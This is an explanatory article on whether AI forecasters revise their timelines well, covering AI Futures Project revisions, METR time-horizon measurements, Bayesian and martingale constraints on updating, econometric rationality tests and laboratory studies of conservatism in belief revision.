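# Do AI forecasters revise their forecasts well when progress departs from their predictions?

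## What an AI forecast is and what it means to revise one

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict how fast artificial intelligence will improve and when it will reach specified levels of ability. Academics survey AI researchers for their predictions, the website Metaculus pools the estimates of hundreds of forecasters, company leaders name dates, and a few small groups build quantitative models. One of those groups is the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and which publishes revisions to its forecasts in unusual detail. All of these forecasters eventually see progress run faster or slower than they predicted, and have to decide whether and how to revise their forecasts.

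### What forecasters publish

The most familiar kind of AI forecast is the date AI will reach a milestone, such as matching human experts. People in the field call this a timeline. Its weakness is that nobody can check it for years.

An indicator forecast gives the value of some measurable quantity on a given day, such as a benchmark score or a company's annual revenue. It can be checked soon, and the result can be evidence about the arrival date. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo said in advance that he would count it as evidence for earlier dates if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and for later dates if it only doubled.

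A scenario strings many dated claims into a story. The best-known example is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025. One co-author summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to work with, even when it is unlikely. Ten independent claims, each 80% likely, have only about an 11% chance of all coming true, so it makes more sense to assess a scenario claim by claim than to ask whether the whole of it was right.

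A deviation is the gap between a prediction and what people later observe. For example, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. A revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same thing by the same person or group.

### One forecast, several dates

A forecaster who thinks carefully about a milestone will not have a single year in mind. She will have a probability for each year, which together make a distribution over dates. Here is an invented one, which she might hold at the start of 2027:

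| Milestone arrives in | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 18% | 14% | 10% | 7% | 5% | 46% |
| Running total | 18% | 32% | 42% | 49% | 54% | 100% |

Suppose the forecaster gives no single year after 2031 more than a 4% chance. Her most likely year, the mode, is 2027. Her median, the date by which she thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, falls in 2031. A newspaper could truthfully report that she considers 2027 the most likely year, even though she thinks there is an 82% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year.

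Distributions of this kind usually stretch further toward late dates than early ones, because a milestone can't arrive in the past but can be delayed by decades. As of December 2025, Lifland's distribution for one coding milestone had a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90% point in 2085. The 90% point was more than fifty years after the median, while the 10% point was only five years before it.

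Mixing up the two numbers can create a revision out of nothing, or enlarge a real one. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the group's old modal year with a newer figure based on median values. Since the mode tends to come first, that comparison exaggerates how far anyone moved. (The newer figure wasn't quite a median either. It was the date that the group's model gives when every input sits at its median value, and this can differ a good deal from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs.)

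### What is supposed to arrive

Most published forecast dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost everything. There is no agreement on a more precise definition. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term and instead forecasts narrower milestones, two of which recur throughout this subject.

The Automated Coder (AC) is the nearer milestone. Under the AI Futures Project's August 2026 definition, AC arrives when the top AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its coding AIs. The formal version compares a company that has human coders and no AI with one that has AI and no human coders. AC arrives when the second company writes software as productively as the first while using no more than 5% of its computing power on the coding AIs.

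Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is much broader. A system counts as TED-AI if it matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. For modelling purposes, the group asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States if it were placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI in its recent charts.

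Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast date more than news does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, describes this gap as puzzling, since occupations are just bundles of tasks. Perhaps some respondents pictured a world where people keep a few jobs that machines could do, such as the priesthood, or perhaps they didn't think very carefully. If one researcher answered 2047 to the first question and another answered 2116 to the second, the 69-year difference might come mostly from the questions.

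80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus's definition of AGI is stricter than many people intend, because it requires general robotic skill, but also looser, because it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or produce original scientific insight. Someone who moves between the Metaculus question and TED-AI is therefore switching to a target that is stricter in some ways and looser in others.

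Even one person's record can switch between milestones without making this obvious. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's median AGI forecasts combines a 2018 answer about machines reaching parity with human intelligence, a 2020 remark about a "point of no return" and a 2023 estimate for automating 99% of fully remote jobs. The group had little choice, since these were the records it had. But part of any change in the dates may reflect the change of milestone rather than a change in his views.

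### METR's time horizon

Several of these forecasts lean on one indicator. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can complete, where "long" refers to the time the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

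$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted for each AI model. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined in the same way and is always shorter, by a factor of $4^{1/b}$. For instance, if *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

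A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; AI agents usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the AI's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

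The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters summarise its growth by a doubling time. A doubling every four months, the approximate recent pace, multiplies the horizon by eight in a year. Predicted arrival dates are very sensitive to the doubling time. When Kokotajlo ran his model in December 2025 with purely exponential growth, it predicted AC in 2034. Changing only the doubling time, to four months, brought that forward to 2030.

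METR's measurements are less certain for the most capable recent models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the climb from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but notes that METR's confidence interval for the latter runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tasks provided little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

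METR has since moved the ceiling with new evaluations, published on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

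How hard it is to lengthen an AI's time horizon tenfold depends on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who expected the second gain to come as easily as the first would have been too optimistic.

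The other reason is that METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That would correspond to a horizon of a few hours at most, well short of the 12 hours METR measured on its own tasks for a model released in February. The two figures come from different tasks and different ways of estimating human time, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, it leaves unclear how long a horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years.

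### Why a forecast changes

Forecasters may change a published date because they have new observations, have changed the model behind the forecast, have changed the definition or the conditions, or have listened to other people. A revision can be a response to a deviation from the forecast only if new observations prompted it.

In July 2022, for example, Lifland wrote that he had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks, MATH (mathematical problems) and MMLU (exam-style questions), and he moved his median forecast for AGI earlier.

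The AI Futures Project's new model of December 2025, run with Lifland's median inputs, put a superhuman coder (an older and more demanding milestone than AC) in December 2031, about five years later than the comparable version of the old model. The group attributed about two of those years to a smaller assumed effect of AI on AI research before that milestone, partly because it had found mistakes in the old model. About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and another from modelling the computing power that experiments need. The last year came from revised parameters, including 0.6 years because METR's 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted. The group therefore tied about an eighth of the total change directly to a missed prediction. The other changes may well have been improvements, but they are little evidence of how the forecasters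 handle surprising news.

The conditions a forecast assumes can change even when its date does not. In August 2026 the group decided that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. It had not settled the matter before then. Some members had already been assuming this, while the group's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. The assumption matters when forecasts are graded. If a government forces a long pause and AC arrives late, the delay does not show that a forecaster who gave an early date under the new assumption was wrong.

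Forecasters sometimes revise because of other people's opinions. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 and later recalled that he did so at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. Such deference can be sensible, since the others may know something the forecaster doesn't, but it can also lead several forecasters to change their forecasts together because of one person's evidence.

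In practice, the causes of a revision can be hard to separate. When Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument by Lifland and a colleague, but added that he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) lists the switch to a new version of METR's horizon measurements as the first reason for moving Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028. That switch is probably partly new evidence and partly a change in how progress is measured.

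### Two ways to judge a revision

Whether a revision was justified depends on how much the evidence the forecaster had at the time should have moved her. She underreacts if she moves less than the evidence warrants and overreacts if she moves more. A horizon estimate of 12 hours should move her less if its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours than if it runs from 11 to 13. Her starting point matters too, because a rational forecaster's current probability is already an average of the probabilities she expects to hold later (the martingale property).

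Revising well also depends on timing. In November 2026, a METR report on Anthropic prompted a round of revisions toward earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction but complained that many people were belatedly responding to evidence that had been available for months. He also worried that some were now going too far. On his account, a revision in the right direction can still show that the forecaster had been underreacting.

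A revision can be justified by the evidence and still move the forecast further from the outcome. Suppose progress on a benchmark stalls for six months and a forecaster pushes back her date for a milestone, but an unforeseen discovery then delivers it early. Her revision was justified, but it made her forecast less accurate than that of someone who had started with the same date and stubbornly ignored the stall.

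The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

No one can yet compute such a score for a forecast that puts TED-AI in 2035. For now, we can only measure accuracy on claims whose dates have passed, which are mostly predictions of benchmark scores and revenues, and the early parts of scenarios.

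## What probability theory requires of a revision

Probability theory limits how a forecaster should revise her forecast for the Automated Coder (AC), given what she already believed, but it doesn't determine which date she should give.

### The martingale property

Suppose she gives AC a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and over the coming year she will learn whether METR's time horizon is growing fast or slowly. She thinks fast growth is 30% likely and would raise her probability to 75%. Slow growth is 70% likely and would lower it to 25%. She can't choose these numbers independently of one another. By the law of total expectation, the probability of an event *A* is the average of its probabilities given each possible piece of evidence *e*, weighted by how likely that evidence is:

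$$P(A)=\sum_e P(e)\,P(A\mid e)=0.3\times 0.75+0.7\times 0.25=0.40$$

If she updates by Bayes' rule, $P(A\mid e)$ is the probability she will hold after seeing *e*. The sum is therefore the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, and it has to equal the one she holds now. Writing $p_t$ for her probability at time *t*:

$$E[\,p_{t+1}\mid\text{all she knows at }t\,]=p_t$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A forecaster whose probabilities form a martingale does not expect them, on average, to rise or fall. If the probabilities she might give next year average 50%, she should say 50% today.

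She may still think her probability is more likely to move in one direction than the other. In the example, she is 70% sure that it will fall, but the fall would be 15 points and the rise would be 35, so the expected change is zero (0.7 × 15 = 0.3 × 35).

The property also limits how often a small probability can grow large. If she thinks there is a chance *q* that her probability will reach *k* times its present value *p*, that possibility contributes at least *qkp* to the average, which must equal *p*. So *q* can't exceed 1/*k*. For example, she should give her probability at most a 50% chance of doubling and at most a 10% chance of growing tenfold.

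All of this is relative to her own beliefs, so an observer who knows more than she does may be able to predict her revisions. It applies only to the probability of a fixed claim, such as "AC by the end of 2030", and to the mean of her distribution over dates, if it has one. It does not apply to medians or modes, which forecasters usually publish.

### Carlsmith's argument

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the martingale property to criticise a pattern he had seen in himself and others. After trying a new model such as GPT-4, many people become much more worried that AI will cause a catastrophe. This makes sense for people whom the model surprised. But some of them had expected AI to improve about that fast, and seeing what they expected shouldn't have changed their level of worry much. Carlsmith suspected that they had accepted the forecast in the abstract and only took it seriously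 once they saw the model.

He gave the example of someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and who would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her probability of catastrophe today has to be 42%. If she says 10% because GPT-6 still feels remote, she is making a mistake that she could find now.

Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake. In 2021 he published a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems were built. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant.

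The same check works on timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives AC by 2030 a 40% chance. She is 80% sure that AI will master a certain benchmark next year, and knows that she would then raise her forecast to 60%. Her numbers are inconsistent, because the benchmark case alone contributes 48% (80% of 60%) to the average of her possible later forecasts. That average would exceed 40% even if she dropped to 0% in the other case.

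Carlsmith warned against taking this too far. Soon after publishing his 5% estimate, he more than doubled it. By the martingale property, he should have thought a revision that large was less than 50% likely. He said he might have seen enough worrying evidence to justify the change, but he was also willing to say that the old number was wrong. A forecaster who finds an error in her reasoning should correct all of it at once, even if the jump makes her earlier forecast look bad. For instance, when the AI Futures Project found mistakes in its old model, it had no reason to phase in the corrections.

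### Why a rational forecast can drift

Some people go further and treat any steady trend in a forecast as a sign of irrationality. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, an online essay, offers a counterexample. Suppose someone believes that AI will cause an apocalypse unless somebody first works out how to make it safe, which could happen at any time. Each month without a solution slightly raises her probability of apocalypse, while a solution would greatly lower it. A rise is more likely in any given month, but the small chance of a large fall balances it.

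Timelines can drift for the same reason. The simplest example is a milestone with a constant hazard, meaning that if it hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving in the next short interval is always the same. With a hazard of 5% a year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is $e^{-0.05t}$, and the median arrival date is ln 2 / 0.05, or 13.9 years away. If it hasn't arrived five years later, the median is still 13.9 years away, so the forecaster's published date has moved back five years even though she has only applied her original beliefs.

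| Years passed without the event | Chance of getting this far without it | Median, in years from the start | Chance of arrival within the original 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 13.9 | 63% |
| 5 | 78% | 18.9 | 53% |
| 10 | 61% | 23.9 | 39% |
| 15 | 47% | 28.9 | 22% |

The probability of arrival within the original 20 years is a martingale. At the start, there is a 22% chance that the milestone arrives in the first five years, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 78% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 53%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 63%, the same as the starting probability.

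The median behaves differently, with a 78% chance of slipping by five years. In the other 22% of cases, the milestone arrives after 2.4 years on average, about 11.5 years before the original median. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities, she should expect her median to move about 1.4 years later. So a forecaster can know in advance that her median will probably slip, and even that it will slip on average, without having made an error.

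How far her median should slip depends on the shape of her distribution. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, as it might if she thinks AI is approaching a threshold, and the median is again 13.9 years away. After five uneventful years, the median moves back by less than a year. Now suppose instead that she doesn't know whether the hazard is 10% or 2% a year and thinks the two equally likely. Her median starts at about 14 years. Five uneventful years make the lower hazard more plausible, so the median moves back by eight years, to about 22 years from the start.

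The invented distribution that gave the milestone an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, with a median in 2031, changes in the same way. If 2027 passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, she must divide each remaining probability by 0.82. Her most likely year becomes 2028, and her median moves to 2033 at the earliest. A critic who saw only the two medians might think bad news for AI had led her to add two years.

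### How large a revision should be

Besides noting how much time has passed, forecasters measure how fast AI is progressing and compare it with what they predicted. Suppose a scenario puts a milestone 24 months away, and measurements so far give a pace multiplier of 0.65, meaning progress has been 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. If we take the measurement at face value, the milestone is 24 / 0.65, or about 37 months away.

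That is usually too large a revision, because the measurement is imperfect and the forecaster had some reason for her original view. To combine the two, she needs to put a number on how sure she was of each. Suppose she originally thought that the pace would be about 1, with a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithm of the pace) whose spread was 0.4. This gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the true pace lies between 0.67 and 1.49. Suppose also that the measurement has an error with a spread of 0.3 on the same scale. Bayes' rule then gives the measurement this weight:

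$$w=\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+0.3^2}=0.64$$

The revised pace is $1^{0.36}\times 0.65^{0.64}$, or about 0.76, which puts the milestone about 32 months away. Her new distribution is still wide, with an 80% range of about 23 to 43 months.

The spreads of 0.4 and 0.3 are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Spread of her prior | Spread of the measurement error | Weight on the measurement | Revised pace | Months to the milestone |
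|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 35 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 27 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 36 |

A forecaster who moves only from 24 months to 27 might be very confident in her scenario or might distrust the measurement. We can't tell which from her revision alone, because for a given measurement, the size of the revision depends only on the ratio of her uncertainty about the scenario to her uncertainty about the measurement. We also can't tell whether she underreacted unless she stated her uncertainty before the measurement came in.

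Her prior belief also matters, since people sometimes publish a scenario that is faster than their own best guess. If her prior was centred on a pace of 0.8, she already expected the milestone in 30 months. With the original spreads, the same measurement moves her forecast to about 34 months. She revises by only four months because the measurement surprised her less than it would someone who took the scenario as a median.

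Suppose a second, independent measurement also gives 0.65. The forecaster who started from the original prior moves from 32 months to about 34, and after a third and a fourth measurement with the same result she is at about 35. (These are all estimates of how long the original stretch will take, without subtracting the time that has passed.) She has revised in the same direction four times, by smaller and smaller amounts, and each revision was correct. After the first measurement she expected later ones to average around 0.76, so each further 0.65 was still somewhat lower than she expected.

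The calculation assumes that the measurements are independent. If they come from the same set of benchmark tasks, they may share the same flaw, and repeating them shouldn't make her much more confident. The calculation also assumes a constant pace. In a scenario where AI speeds up AI research, a slow start may postpone the speed-up, and dividing the remaining months by the present pace would then give a poor estimate of the delay.

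### Three statistical tests

It is hard to tell whether a single revision was the right size, so economists look for patterns across many revisions. Three of their tests could in principle apply to AI forecasters.

**Correlation between revisions.** Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed that a forecaster's revisions should be uncorrelated with her earlier revisions. This follows from the martingale property: if her expected next revision is always zero, it is zero after a rise and zero after a fall. Writing $r_t$ for the latest revision to a forecast of a fixed event, the test estimates

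$$r_t=\beta+\lambda r_{t-1}+u_t$$

where β is a constant and *u* is noise. A rational forecaster has λ = 0. A positive λ suggests underreaction: if λ is 0.4, a forecaster who has just raised a probability by 10 points will on average raise it by another 4 next time. A negative λ suggests overreaction, because she tends to take back part of each move. Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50.

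The test requires a series of forecasts of the same event and a lot of revisions, but it can be run without knowing the outcome. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, had 188,639 individual forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. Each forecaster could supply 24 monthly forecasts for a single target year. They measured revisions over three months because some forecasters only updated quarterly, so monthly revisions would have included too many zeros.

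For forecasts made close to the end of the target year, they also estimated a λ of about 0.4 for the average forecast, but found much less rigidity in individual forecasts. An average can be rigid even if every individual reacts perfectly to the news they see. Suppose that only a third of forecasters look at the news each month, and that those who look at it immediately revise to the right answer. The average will still take months to catch up, and its revisions will be positively correlated. A slow drift in a Metaculus community forecast is therefore weak evidence that any individual on Metaculus underreacts.

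**Errors and revisions.** Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested forecasts against outcomes. If *x* is the outcome and $F_t$ is the forecast, their approach is to estimate

$$x-F_t=c+K(F_t-F_{t-1})+e_t$$

A forecaster who uses her information fully has *K* = 0, because her latest revision shouldn't help predict her error. If *K* is 0.5, then after raising a forecast by 10 units she is still 5 units too low on average, which suggests underreaction. A negative *K* suggests overreaction. When a crowd's average is slow to change only because a share λ of its members haven't looked at the news, *K* equals λ/(1 − λ), so *K* is 0.5 if one third of them haven't looked.

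This test needs outcomes, and there is none for AC. Benchmark scores do have outcomes, but someone has to decide which version to use. Dovern and colleagues preferred the Nordhaus test partly because governments revise their growth figures, and METR has likewise revised its time horizons. Frydman, in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable…*, points out that the test also assumes people's forecasting strategies stay the same over time. AI forecasters often rebuild their models, so a coefficient estimated across several years might not describe any method they used.

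**Movement and uncertainty.** Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compared how much a person's probability moves with how much she learns. They measured uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and movement by adding up the squared changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster, the two match on average:

$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right]=E\left[p_{\text{start}}(1-p_{\text{start}})-p_{\text{end}}(1-p_{\text{end}})\right]$$

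For any single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals $(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1})$. The first factor is known at time *t*, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so their product also averages zero.

In the opening example, the forecaster went from 40% to either 75% or 25%. Her expected movement is 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.7 × 0.15², or 0.0525. Her uncertainty falls by the same amount in both cases, from 0.24 to 0.1875. Over the life of a question that resolves, expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start, so a forecast that starts at 50% should produce 0.25 of movement on average.

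Too much movement in a forecaster's predictions suggests that she overreacts to news or neglects her prior, while too little suggests that she underreacts or relies too heavily on her prior. Augenblick and Rabin tested over three thousand people's forecasts of geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than a rational forecaster would show.

A single series of forecasts can sometimes be strong evidence that a forecaster moves too much. Augenblick and Rabin proved that if a question starts at 50%, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of accumulating more than 2.07 of movement. Thirteen swings between 30% and 70% would exceed that. But no single series can prove that someone moves too little, because a rational forecaster can move toward an answer in tiny steps. For ordinary use across many questions, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which takes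 about a dozen resolved questions if they all start at 50%. That is the minimum for the statistics to be reliable, and detecting a modest bias would take more questions.

### Why AI forecasts are hard to test

The most basic problem is that AI forecasters tend to publish dates without the full probability distribution. Augenblick and Rabin showed that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be highly likely for some rational person. A forecaster whose expected date moves from 2030 to 2035 and back could be rational if she saw a small chance of a date centuries away. The test compares the size of each move with how uncertain she was, so it works for expected values only if she also reports the variance. A published median is even less useful for this test than an expected value.

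Another problem is that the most important milestones haven't arrived. In the earlier example of a constant 5% hazard, a forecaster who updates monthly on whether the milestone will arrive within 20 years goes from 63% to zero in 240 small steps if it never arrives. Her total movement is about 0.002, while her uncertainty falls by 0.23. She seems to underreact enormously, but the identity holds only on average, and the large jumps occur in the histories where the milestone arrived. A researcher who studies only unreached milestones leaves those histories out. The same selection affects the Nordhaus test, since revisions due only to the passage of time all go in the same direction.

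Series of AI forecasts are also short. A forecaster who publishes a new date twice a year has produced ten forecasts after five years, perhaps for several milestones. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considered how to make a test more powerful by pooling forecasts of different events when there are only a few forecasts of each. An AI researcher could similarly pool one person's forecasts for many benchmarks. But if AI as a whole progresses faster than expected in a given year, all those forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, so twenty benchmarks may provide little more information than one or two.

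These tests therefore work best on series of probabilities for short-term questions with fixed wording, such as whether a benchmark score will pass some level by December. Forecasting websites can supply these series, but people may revise such forecasts differently from how they revise their dates for AGI.

### Should you "just update all the way"?

The essay on updating all the way was a reply to people in the rationalist community, an online group interested in applying probability to everyday thinking. These people tell someone who becomes slightly more worried about AI every year to notice the trend and adopt now the level of worry it is heading towards. This is good advice for someone who has been gradually giving up a view she no longer has reason to hold. If she thought one specific obstacle blocked dangerous AI, and that obstacle has gone, she should make the whole revision now instead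 of spreading it over five years.

Extrapolating from past revisions would mislead a forecaster who gives a milestone the same chance of arriving each year. Seeing her median slip later every year, she might jump to "never", and she would be badly wrong if the milestone then arrived. A run of revisions in one direction is less suspicious if a large revision in the other direction was a real possibility. Someone whose timeline has shortened with every new model could ask herself what would have lengthened it, and how likely she thought that was beforehand. If she had given a stall in progress a 20% chance each year, and would have revised four times as far in response to a stall as she did in response to continued progress, four revisions in a row toward earlier dates had about a 41% chance. If she can't name anything that would have lengthened her timeline, the trend is more suspicious.

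Even then, extrapolating the trend may be the wrong correction. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a steady trend can come from counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose one technical result persuades a series of experts, who announce their changes of mind one after another. Someone who can't evaluate the result moves her forecast a little after each announcement, and by the end she may have moved it too far. She should then move it part of the way back, and extrapolating would increase her error. This seems a real danger in AI forecasting, where many people read the same few evaluations and one another's reactions to them.

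An overconfident forecaster can often see the crowd move toward her view, so this movement does not prove skill, though people who moved early sometimes cite it as proof. Suppose a crowd gives 80% to each of twenty events and sixteen happen. Someone who said 95% every time will see the crowd move toward her forecast sixteen times. Her average Brier score is still worse than the crowd's, at 0.18 against 0.16, because she loses more on the four failures than she gains on the sixteen successes.

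### How often should a probability move?

A related dispute concerns how much a careful forecaster should fidget. Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, considered someone who starts at a 50% probability of AI catastrophe and moves up or down by one point at a time until she reaches 0% or 100%. The expected number of steps is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(\text{step size})^2}=\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.01^2}=2{,}500$$

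Augenblick and Rabin's identity implies that a forecast that starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time should take an average of 2,500 steps to reach 0% or 100%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is four or five revisions a week. The average is 1,600 steps for a forecast that starts at 20% or 80%, and 99 for one that starts at 1% or 99%.

A commenter named Lawrence objected that the result depends on evidence arriving steadily in small amounts. If each revision is ten percentage points instead of one, the expected number of revisions falls from 2,500 to 25. In the extreme case, the forecaster learns nothing until the catastrophe happens or ten years pass without it. While she waits, her probability drifts by a fraction of a point each week, and she has a 50% chance of making one large revision during the decade.

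Kwa and Lawrence later published a joint position. They agreed that Lawrence's extreme case is almost never realistic for a well-informed forecaster, and that a rational forecaster could move by a point or more in most weeks even if much of the evidence came from a few large events. Kwa compared this with the stock market, where moves of 1% in a week are common and moves of 10% happen a couple of times a decade. They noted that superforecasters make many small revisions, and that rounding these into fewer, larger ones makes their near-term forecasts less accurate. But neither recommended trying to move by a point every week. They thought it better to consider the question directly than to react to each news story or count one's revisions.

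The calculation is more useful as a check on someone whose forecast already changes a lot. One reader noticed that his probability of catastrophe was changing by 5 points every one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, he should expect to make about 100 changes of that size in total, or ten a year if the question takes ten years to settle. He was making 17 to 52 a year and concluded that he was updating too much.

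## Experiments on how people revise forecasts

Psychologists have compared people's revisions with Bayes' rule since the 1960s. Most of the early work took place in laboratories, where the experimenter knows the right answer. Later researchers studied forecasts of real events, and a few have asked people about AI.

### Bags of chips

Suppose one bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. An experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that she picked the mostly red bag?

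Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so only the surplus of four red chips matters:

$$\text{odds}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{8-4}\approx 29.6$$

That is a probability of 97%. Most people say something between 70% and 80%.

The psychologist Ward Edwards called this conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), he reviewed such experiments and concluded that people revise in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires, but not far enough. As a rough rule, it takes two to five observations to move someone as far as one observation should. At that rate, the four surplus chips count for only 0.8 to 2 chips, which gives an answer between 66% and 84%, about what people say. Edwards thought this happened mainly because people are bad at combining many pieces of evidence.

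Later experiments found that people are not always conservative and overreact in some settings, so AI forecasters can't reliably correct their revisions by making every one a few times larger.

### When the trend may have changed

The bag in Edwards's problem stays the same throughout, but AI forecasters also have to consider that the process they are forecasting may have changed. When a new model does surprisingly well, they have to judge whether progress has sped up or the result was a fluke.

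Massey and Wu (2005) built a laboratory version of this problem in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. A computer draws balls from a mostly red urn, but before each draw it has a fixed chance of switching permanently to a mostly blue one. The draws are precise signals if the urns are very different (90% red and 10% red) and noisy signals if they are similar (60% and 40%). The setting is unstable if a switch is likely and stable otherwise. Subjects knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch.

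Massey and Wu predicted that people would pay too much attention to the balls and too little to the system producing them, a tendency they called system neglect. If people react to a blue ball in much the same way in every setting, they should underreact most in unstable settings with precise signals, where the ball is strong evidence of a switch. They should overreact most in stable settings with noisy signals, where it is weak evidence.

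In the first study, 40 people each saw 18 sequences of ten balls. After each ball, they gave the probability of a switch. Massey and Wu compared each revision with the one Bayes' rule required, starting from that person's own previous answer, so that an earlier mistake didn't make a later revision look wrong. After blue balls, people underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. In the most unstable and precise setting, the median revision was 12 percentage points when it should have been 23. In the most stable and noisy setting, it was 2 points when it should have been 6.

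As predicted, revisions fell short by more points in the first of these settings. But people there also made a larger share of the revision they should have made, half compared with about 40% in the other setting, so the raw revisions support system neglect less than they seem to. Better support comes from a fitted model, in which people treated each ball from the noisiest urns as if it were worth 1.8 balls and each ball from the most precise urns as if it were worth 0.8.

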